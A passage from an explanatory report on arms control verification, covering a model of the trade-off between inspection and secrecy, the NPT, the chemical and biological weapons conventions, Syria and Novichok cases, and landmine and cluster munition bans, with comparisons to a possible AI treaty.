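Suppose *d* = 0.9, *s* = 0.1, *k* = 0.1, *G* = 5 and *S* = 1. The condition becomes 0.09 + 0.81*q* ≥ 0.35, so A must catch cheating at least 32 per cent of the time. If secret work succeeded twice as often (*s* = 0.2), A would have to catch it at least 86 per cent of the time. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs far closer monitoring.

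If satellites alone catch enough cheating, the two states can make a "closed" deal without inspections. If satellites catch only 20 per cent of cheating when 32 per cent is needed, B must allow inspections, but A must not learn so much from them that it would rather attack or build weapons than keep the deal. If B could safely allow inspections that catch up to 50 per cent of cheating, any detection rate between 32 and 50 per cent would support an "open" deal. If B could safely allow only 25 per cent, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

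It also follows that if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. B would lose nothing by opening up completely, and A could respond to cheating as soon as it began.

### Evidence for the trade-off

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that hid the weapons programmes and protected him personally. He had reason to fear the inspections, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether granting an inspection request would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed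 to the 2003 invasion.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers provided enough monitoring. Aircraft factories could switch between civilian and military production, so a limit on air forces required inspectors, which Britain refused to accept. Its navy feared that inspectors would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

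A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, while the SALT I agreements succeeded in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to count missile silos. The INF Treaty needed inspectors because the missiles it covered were mobile and could be hidden from satellites. The United States at first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed far narrower access. The American monitors at Votkinsk had a sensor that could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing the permitted missile's design.

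Russia's suspension of New START fits the pattern. Ukrainian drones struck Engels, a Russian strategic bomber base, in December 2022. Putin accused the West of helping with such attacks and said it was absurd to let Americans inspect the same bases.

### Objections to the model

Some scholars doubt that inspections could ever have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the American-led Iraq Survey Group established this at modest cost. But the group worked after Saddam had fallen, in an occupied country where nobody could refuse the inspectors, and no great power will accept those conditions.

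Other scholars blame domestic politics or a desire for superiority. The historian John Maurer stresses that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply by agreement, and that hawks would have less to complain about if inspections were safe. Their argument about superiority assumes that the weaker side would give up its chance to catch up in return for something else. China's refusal to accept a nuclear ceiling suggests that the weaker side may not.

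The trade-off is also hard to measure separately from the outcome it is supposed to explain. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in the late 1980s after its political leaders decided that the generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. Gorbachev judged the risk differently and wanted an agreement, though Soviet factories were no less sensitive than before. Public positions are an unreliable guide too. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in an appendix that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it considered unsafe for itself, because it was confident the Soviets would refuse.

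The model also leaves out false alarms, although the paper notes that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain. These objections weaken the claim that the trade-off is the main reason for arms races. It remains an obstacle, however, since governments on both sides wrote about it in secret documents.

### Technologies with civilian uses

Jane Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, extended the argument in 2023 by asking which technologies make the trade-off worse. For each of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, they examined whether an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access if the two uses look alike, and that access exposes many other secrets if the technology is widely used.

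| Military and civilian uses | Spread | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Best prospects for a treaty |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear fuel plants | Treaties with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships | Treaties that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites | Almost no treaties |

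Arms control in space became harder as the technology changed. In the 1960s, American intelligence could easily identify what Soviet satellites were for, and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find a safe way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

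Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the last row, where they expect limits on capabilities to fail, and suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead. Large data centres, however, may be easier to find than the software they run. Their sorting of past weapons is persuasive, but they did it knowing which negotiations had succeeded, whereas their placement of AI is a forecast.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

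The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is an unequal bargain. It recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by every party, in Article VI, "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

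The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together at the height of their rivalry, because neither wanted more nuclear states. Their allies had to accept most of the inspections. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they accepted inspections, partly to reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. The treaty is part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies and pressure on countries that tried to build nuclear weapons.

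The five recognized nuclear-weapon states owe much less under the Non-Proliferation Treaty than its other members do, and nobody can enforce what they do owe. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that Article VI requires states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as start them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear bombs, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014. The United States, Russia and China had not accepted the court's jurisdiction, so those cases never began. The judges dismissed the case against Britain in 2016, on the president's casting vote, because they found no legal dispute between the two countries.

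The parties review the treaty every five years or so, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without one, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA inspection. Do Hung Viet, who chaired the conference, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the lack of a document a tragedy (RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026)).

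The 11th NPT Review Conference's failure to agree on a final document did not change any country's legal duties, and IAEA inspections do not depend on such a document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue had also deadlocked the conferences of 2015 and 2022, and argues that such issues should not be the focus. The attacks on Iran could do more lasting damage, because a country that accepts inspectors reveals where its nuclear plants are, and other governments have now seen two nuclear-armed states bomb plants that inspectors were monitoring.

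### Did the treaties constrain anyone?

On a sceptical reading, the treaties recorded what both sides already wanted. Gorbachev needed to cut military spending and feared American missiles that could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes. When New START took effect, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads on 521 missiles and bombers, already below both of the treaty's ceilings. Once Russian leaders wanted intermediate-range missiles again, the INF Treaty did not stop them.

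The other reading is that common interests made the treaties possible, but both governments still needed the treaties to act on those interests safely. Washington and Moscow may both have wanted fewer missiles in 1987, though neither would have destroyed its own on trust. Inspections let each side disarm while it watched the other do so.

American conduct is the best evidence that a treaty held a great power back even after its interests had changed. The United States saw a growing military need for land-based missiles in Asia and had long had the technology to build them, but it held off until it had formally withdrawn from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Just 16 days later, it tested a land-based cruise missile to more than 500 kilometres. New START also required it to make real cuts, since it had declared 1,800 deployed warheads in 2011, above the treaty's limit of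 1,550.

Russia's record is more mixed. According to the United States, Russia secretly violated the INF Treaty for years and faced few consequences until the treaty collapsed. The secrecy suggests that Russia still valued appearing to comply. Yet even after suspending New START, Russia seems to have stayed close to the treaty's warhead limit. It may have done so out of respect for the limit, or because it had no use for more deployed weapons while fighting an expensive war in Ukraine.

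The treaties also gave each military reliable figures for the other's forces, which it could not fully obtain by spying. When the governments last exchanged figures, in September 2022, the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia 1,549, one below the limit. Planners on each side now have to estimate the other's total, and cautious planners will estimate high.

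## The bans on chemical and biological weapons

Unlike nuclear missiles, which governments own and inspectors can count, chemical and biological weapons can be made with equipment that private companies use to make pesticides and vaccines. A treaty against them therefore has to deal with a civilian industry, as an AI treaty would. The United States, Russia and China have joined two such treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, does not.

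### Declarations and routine inspections

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let states keep it. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans making and holding it. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as farming or medicine, and the type and amount fit that purpose. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that this definition also covers chemicals not yet invented. An AI treaty that defined its ban by purpose could similarly continue to apply as new models replace old ones.

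Each party declares its weapons, its former weapons factories and its relevant industrial sites. The convention sorts the most important chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Those in Schedule 1, such as sarin, have little or no peaceful use, while industry makes those in Schedule 3 in bulk. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit sites to check the declarations. They had made 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by August 2025, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Of the 200 they made that year, 130 were at plants that handle no listed chemicals in declarable amounts but might be able to make weapons material.

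These visits are spot checks. Nuclear inspectors can try to account for every kilogram of uranium, but Trapp notes that this is rarely possible with chemicals. The American Chemical Society put the number of declared industrial sites at more than 5,000 in 2014. If inspectors chose 200 of 5,000 sites at random each year, each site would have a 4 per cent chance of a visit. A state that misused three declared sites would have about an 11.5 per cent chance of being caught each year, assuming the inspectors recognised what they found. In the reciprocity model, with one-year periods, that is just enough to deter a patient state but far too little to deter an impatient one. Inspectors improve these odds by visiting riskier sites more often, but a state that cheated carefully would use an undeclared site.

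The convention has worked best at destroying declared weapons. Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the world's declared stocks, and both missed the final deadline of April 2012. The other members avoided a formal accusation and instead required timetables, progress reports and visits, which Trapp regards as good management. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. That brought the total destroyed worldwide to 72,304 tonnes, all that the parties had declared. The treaty was only partly responsible, since Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of the American stock, but it gave each side proof that the other was also destroying its weapons.

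### The inspection nobody has requested

A party that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, at any site, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. Only the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority (31 votes). On paper this is one of the strongest powers in any arms control treaty, but no state has ever used it.

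Governments have had occasions to request a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's early years without requesting one. In April 2018 it bombed suspected chemical sites in Syria, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that Paul Walker, a disarmament expert, asked why a government with such detailed intelligence had not sent inspectors first. Trapp answers that states thought a request politically risky and feared that a botched inspection would discredit the procedure. An accuser may also have to reveal its intelligence, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

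The United States has also weakened the procedure at home. The convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the American implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Both provisions again put security ahead of transparency. Defenders of challenge inspections argue that the threat of one may deter cheating even if nobody carries it out, but it isn't possible to tell from the record whether they are right.

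### Syria's hidden arsenal

Syria joined the convention under threat of attack. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States prepared to strike, then agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. The OPCW oversaw the destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

President Bashar al-Assad's government had hidden part of its arsenal. OPCW experts noticed gaps in its declaration in 2014 and kept asking about them. Syrian officials amended the declaration 20 times, but 19 of the experts' 26 questions were still open when Assad fell in December 2024. Investigators also identified 20 incidents of confirmed or likely chemical weapons use, 14 of them involving chlorine.

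Naming the culprit was harder because Russia was Assad's ally. A joint team of the UN and the OPCW blamed Syrian forces for several attacks until Russian vetoes ended its mandate in November 2017. The OPCW's members, who have no veto, then voted to let its own staff identify perpetrators in Syria. In 2020 the staff blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, the first time they had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

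Assad could tolerate losing Syria's vote at the OPCW in The Hague. The American strikes of 2017 and 2018 did him more harm, though many lawyers considered them illegal because the Security Council had not authorised them. The latest attack the OPCW has attributed to his forces was in Douma on 7 April 2018, a week before the second strikes. This timing is only weak evidence that force succeeded where the treaty had failed, because Assad was winning the war by then and had less need of gas, and investigators are still examining an allegation from 2019.

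Inspectors could find what Assad had hidden only once a new government let them. In May 2026 they discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press, 2026). UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta. By early September the OPCW had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*), and Syria was preparing the first court hearing for suspects linked to the programme (CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026)). Evidence can be lost even when the host government cooperates. In January inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious cylinders and learned that someone had sent them to a scrapyard a month earlier (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive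 Council* (2026)).

### Novichok and gas in Ukraine

Russia's breaches are a better test of the law because Russia is a great power. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stocks, Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter, who was also poisoned, survived. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a perfume bottle that contained the poison. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia denies any part in it.

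The OPCW confirmed which chemical the attackers had used, but Britain built the case against Russia through a criminal investigation. Trapp notes that British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian weapons programme but never formally pursued the matter under the convention. More than twenty countries expelled over 150 Russian diplomats, and the United States imposed sanctions. In 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, with Russia's agreement. None of this stopped the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok agent in August 2020, for which the EU and Britain sanctioned six Russian officials.

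Alexei Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments announced that he had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Epibatidine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of listed chemicals, but the OPCW's head said this made no difference, because any poison used to kill is a chemical weapon. The convention's definition covers unlisted poisons, as its drafters intended, but nobody outside Russia can compel an investigation there.

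Three OPCW missions to Ukraine have confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas. The convention lets police use tear gas on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, since soldiers under gas attack cannot tell which gas it is and may answer with something worse. The OPCW did not say who had used the CS. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) explains that its staff may name perpetrators only in Syria and cannot open an investigation on their own initiative. In May 2024, the United States accused Russia of using both riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons.

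Western governments responded with sanctions on Russia's chemical defence units. In November 2023 the OPCW's members also declined to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council, for the first time in the organisation's history. These penalties were small compared with those Russia already faced over the invasion, and other governments had little more to threaten. Russia has stayed in the treaty, denies every breach and is not known to have used nerve agents on the battlefield. It may be holding back because of the ban, or because tear gas is enough to drive soldiers out of trenches.

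### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, making and keeping germs or toxins as weapons. It has nearly 190 parties and a support office of about four people.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors because the Soviet Union refused to admit any and the other drafters did not insist. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought them slow and unreliable compared with nuclear weapons, so the United States and Britain expected to lose little if another country cheated. The technology was also hard to inspect. A vaccine plant can grow anthrax, and a laboratory can turn a small sample into a large stock within weeks, so counting tonnes is pointless.

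A party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Russia tried this in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. UN officials said they knew of no such weapons programme. The Secretary-General can investigate alleged use, but has no authority to inspect a country's laboratories for secret production. The US military's National Defense University describes his power to investigate as now mainly a tool for biological cases.

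The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, but around the time the treaty took effect, the country was building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Tens of thousands of people worked on the wider programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

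In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth and asked for an explanation, but some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Without inspectors, nobody could settle the argument. People who had worked in the wider biological weapons programme later confirmed that it existed. One of them, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit some sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The United States still asserts that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

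The Soviet Union cheated for about two decades and faced almost no consequences. Several of its scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, so the lack of inspections may have encouraged the Soviet programme as well as concealed it.

### From the failed protocol to AI verification

Negotiators began work in 1995 on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the American delegate told them that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. American officials argued that inspectors would miss a determined cheat while learning the secrets of drug companies and of American defences against germ warfare. Supporters replied that a right to look inside a suspicious plant was better than none. That September *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly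 built a germ factory from commercial parts and a model of a Soviet germ bomb, to study the threat. Officials called the work defensive, but inspectors might well have found it hard to tell whether it was.

The parties set up a working group in December 2022 to strengthen the convention, including through measures on compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block the outcome. It missed its preferred deadline of the end of 2025 and has until the next review conference, due by 2027, to finish.

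In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump promised an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. Software could plausibly search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme, and help inspectors decide where to look. But the convention has no inspectors, and a government would have an obvious reason to reject an accusation based on an American model. For most of the time since 2001, Washington had held that no system could verify the ban. The proposal reverses that position, but governments have not yet agreed on a system.

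### Why some weapons limits hold

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre compare past attempts to limit weapons. They conclude that states want to limit a weapon if it seems horrible and not very useful, and that a limit is feasible if it is clear, states can check each other's compliance and few states have to agree. States must also be able to comply with the limit. In 1940, for example, German bombers hit central London by mistake, and the restraint both sides had shown towards cities collapsed.

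Applied to the two bans and to military AI, the factors give roughly these results:

| Factor | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low against troops with masks, higher against the unprotected | Disputed | High |
| Horror | High | High | Varies with the use |
| Clarity of the line | Good, except for tear gas | Good for use, poor for defensive research | Poor for AI as a whole, better for single uses |
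| Ability to check | Fair at declared sites, poor at hidden ones | Poor | Poor for software, better for hardware |
| States needed | Nearly all | Nearly all | Few for the largest models, many for ordinary uses |

The scores for military value are the most open to argument. Gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, and *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier version of the same study from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts this as a real advantage. Analysts often infer that gas has little military value from the fact that armies gave it up, so it is partly circular to explain their decision by that low value. Nixon's advisers and the Soviet general staff reached opposite conclusions about the value of biological weapons in the same decade.

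It is hard to judge how horrifying AI is because the term covers both software that schedules aircraft repairs and weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners find such weapons abhorrent, while some officers expect them to hit fewer civilians. Soldiers can understand a rule against using gas, but a ban on all AI would be about as workable as a ban on industry in 1890. Lamberth and Scharre therefore expect limits only on particular uses.

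They also argue that a limit's legal status has little effect on whether it lasts, because limits last mainly through fear of retaliation. One of their examples is Assad, who gassed people who could not retaliate with gas. If they are right, negotiators should worry less about whether an AI agreement is binding. The chemical ban supports a narrower claim. The treaty could not protect Syrians from Assad, but it gave foreign inspectors a right to enter thousands of private plants, which fear of retaliation alone would not have done.

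Comparing the two bans also suggests that inspections affect the scale of cheating. The biological ban has no inspections, and the Soviet Union built a biological weapons industry in breach of it. Under the chemical ban, which has inspections, the known Russian breaches involve small quantities of nerve agent and battlefield use of less lethal chemicals. Russia was poorer than the Soviet Union and had less use for a chemical arsenal, so the comparison is only suggestive.

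### Inspecting an industry whose product can be copied

Chemical companies accepted inspectors partly because staying outside the convention would have been worse for business. Parties to the convention may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. American manufacturers had helped to design the inspection rules, and in 1997 they lobbied the Senate to ratify. Many drug companies opposed the biological protocol because they feared that a visitor could take a valuable strain of bacteria. An AI treaty would likewise need rules that protect trade secrets and a market that companies lose if their government doesn't join.

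A trained AI model can be restored from a hidden copy, much as a bacterial culture can be regrown from a hidden vial, so watching a company delete a model proves little. Chemical weapons are different, because a government that has destroyed its sarin must manufacture more before it can use any. Models also leak, as Meta's LLaMA did onto a public message board in 2023, soon after the company had released it to approved researchers only.

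Lamberth and Scharre add that a military could pass an inspection and then change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Permanent monitoring might catch this, but it could also raise a false alarm if an army installed a harmless update just before a crisis. Training a leading model still takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical and much harder to copy than software. For weapons, they suggest limits on features that outsiders can see. For example, states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, including those a human steers. The INF Treaty similarly covered conventional missiles because they looked like nuclear ones from outside.

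## Weapons bans adopted without the great powers

The United States, Russia and China all joined the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Smaller states have since adopted three bans without any of them, on antipersonnel landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017). Supporters argue that these treaties restrain even states that haven't joined, by stigmatizing the weapons. They say a government that uses a banned weapon attracts criticism, the weapon's manufacturers lose investors and buyers, and cooperation with allies that have joined the ban becomes more difficult.

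### Leaving the consensus forums

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes near. In the mid-1990s governments discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Geneva treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively cruel. The CCW's parties decide by consensus, and in May 1996 they agreed on a protocol that restricted mines but did not ban them.

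The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* traces the movement for a complete ban on landmines to six aid and human rights groups, which founded the campaign in October 1992. Four years later, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning them. At the final talks, in Oslo, countries could make decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and withdrew when it did not get them. The conference adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September 1997, and 122 countries signed it that December.

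Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, which open in the air and scatter bomblets, many of which fail to explode and then act like landmines. The CCW's members could not agree in November 2006 to negotiate a ban, so Norway gathered willing states in Oslo three months later. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. In 2011 the United States, with Russian and Chinese support, tried to get the CCW to adopt a weaker protocol that would have banned only munitions made before 1980. About 50 states refused because they thought it would legitimize the newer ones.

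Supporters of a nuclear ban went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly declared in 2018 that the treaty would not bind them or contribute to customary law, so they are on record as objectors if a customary rule ever forms.

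Negotiating outside the CCW produced a much stronger agreement, the Mine Ban Treaty, but that treaty binds none of the three great powers. All three have ratified the CCW's 1996 protocol, which is weak.

### Mines outside the treaty

More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, as many as 40 have stopped, including four that never joined the treaty (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). The campaign still lists 12 producers, including Russia and China, but it found signs of active production or development in only four: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea. Open exports had almost ended by the mid-1990s.

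American policy has changed with nearly every president.

| Administration | Policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| Clinton | 1998: aimed to join the treaty by 2006 if the armed forces found alternatives |
| George W. Bush | 2004: dropped that aim, but promised to give up mines that do not switch themselves off |
| Obama | 2014: no use outside the Korean Peninsula |
| Trump, first term | January 2020: commanders could use self-destructing mines anywhere |
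| Biden | June 2022: restored the limit to Korea and barred exports; November 2024: sent mines to Ukraine |
| Trump, second term | December 2025: removed the geographic limits again |

American conduct changed much less. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) records one isolated use, in Afghanistan in 2002, no new production, and no transfers of banned mines until those to Ukraine. The first Trump administration allowed commanders to use mines, but they did not.

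Stigma is one explanation. Another is that American forces spent those years attacking weaker enemies or fighting insurgents, and mines are mainly useful to an army defending a line. Congress had also stopped American mine exports in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the early campaign may deserve some credit for that decision but the treaty does not.

Comparing antipersonnel mines with anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, is a rough way to separate the effect of stigma from that of military need. The United States supplied Ukraine with anti-tank mines for some time before it sent any antipersonnel ones. Military need alone does not easily explain the delay, because both types went to the same army fighting on the same ground. When the Biden administration sent antipersonnel mines, it described the decision as a limited exception. The stigma seems to have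 delayed the transfer, perhaps by more than two years, without preventing it.

Evidence on finance is thinner. Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering in 2002 because it made landmines. The company announced only in 2015 that it had left the business, which does not suggest that losing one shareholder was decisive. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, said in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing weak orders and the difficulty of getting export sales approved in the political climate. American officials had become reluctant to approve sales of a weapon that was killing civilians in Yemen, so the stigma affected Textron through its own government.

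Allies can press each other to comply with a weapons ban or to reject it. Before 2025, every NATO member except the United States belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, and American forces had to move mines they had been storing in Norway. In 2016, however, the United States urged its allies to vote against negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons. Germany, Norway and Belgium sent observers to the first two meetings of the nuclear ban treaty's parties but not to the third, in March 2025. No nuclear-armed state has given up any warheads because of the treaty.

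### What the casualty figures can show

Campaigners counted about 25 people killed or injured each day by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, and about nine a day in 2013. By 2025 the figure had risen to 19 a day, or 6,929 for the year, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

The fall and the rise in casualties are both poor measures of the treaty's effect. Several heavily mined countries, including Angola and Cambodia, stopped fighting around the time it took effect, and casualties would have fallen even without the treaty. Much of the recent increase comes from Myanmar and Syria, which never joined. Syria's total rose by more than half in 2025 because people returned home after Assad fell. The counts also include casualties from unexploded shells, which the treaty does not cover, and from improvised mines, which armed groups lay. Improvised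 mines caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type.

The Mine Ban Treaty's direct effects are easier to identify among its members. It gives them four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their minefields, and they have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Some of those mines would have expired anyway, but governments had no other reason to destroy them all by a deadline. Greece and Ukraine missed their stockpile deadlines, in 2008 and 2010, and still hold mines. In 2024, members reported releasing 1,115 square kilometres of land suspected of containing mines, but they released four-fifths of it after surveys that involved no physical search. The United States never joined the treaty but was the largest donor to this work.

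### Cluster munitions and the war in Ukraine

No state is confirmed to have used cluster munitions while a party to the 2008 ban. States that join a ban often had no plans to use the weapon, but Britain fired cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, then signed the convention and destroyed its stock.

States outside the ban have behaved very differently. Russia has used cluster munitions extensively since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. President Biden agreed in July 2023 to supply Ukraine with American cluster munitions because it was running out of ordinary artillery shells. He had to waive a legal restriction on exporting munitions that leave many unexploded bomblets. Particle News reports at least seven American transfers by October 2024.

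The restraint that campaigners had won elsewhere has since weakened. Israel's last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped production by 2020, but Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that Israel has resumed it under a three-year contract with the American military. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the ban. Russia cast the only other vote against it, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 outside the convention. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine. One of the companies involved is from Bulgaria, a party to the ban.

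Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. The worst year on record was 2022, with at least 1,172. Most of the recent casualties therefore come from one war between two states outside the convention.

### The members that left

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions ban. It had never owned such weapons. Its government argued that Russia was using them freely, and that a small country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports that 47 countries condemned the decision.

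Five countries then left the Mine Ban Treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had said in March 2025 that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for a more dangerous future. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

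The armed forces of Latvia, Estonia and Finland had recently seen little need to leave the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. Latvia's army assessed the question in January 2024 and advised against withdrawal, and its commander said far more efficient weapons existed. In December 2024 the head of Estonia's forces told parliament that the country could be defended without leaving. The Finnish military had written in 2022 that it did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. The generals may have changed their minds as they watched the war in Ukraine, where minefields stalled a major offensive in 2023. Politicians may also have wanted to send Russia a signal, regardless of the mines' military value.

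Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty instead, arguing that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances. The campaign replies that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. The other parties agreed in December 2025 that suspension was not permitted, but they only called on Ukraine to engage with them. They expressed "regret" over the five departures, which New Zealand and four Latin American states considered too weak a word.

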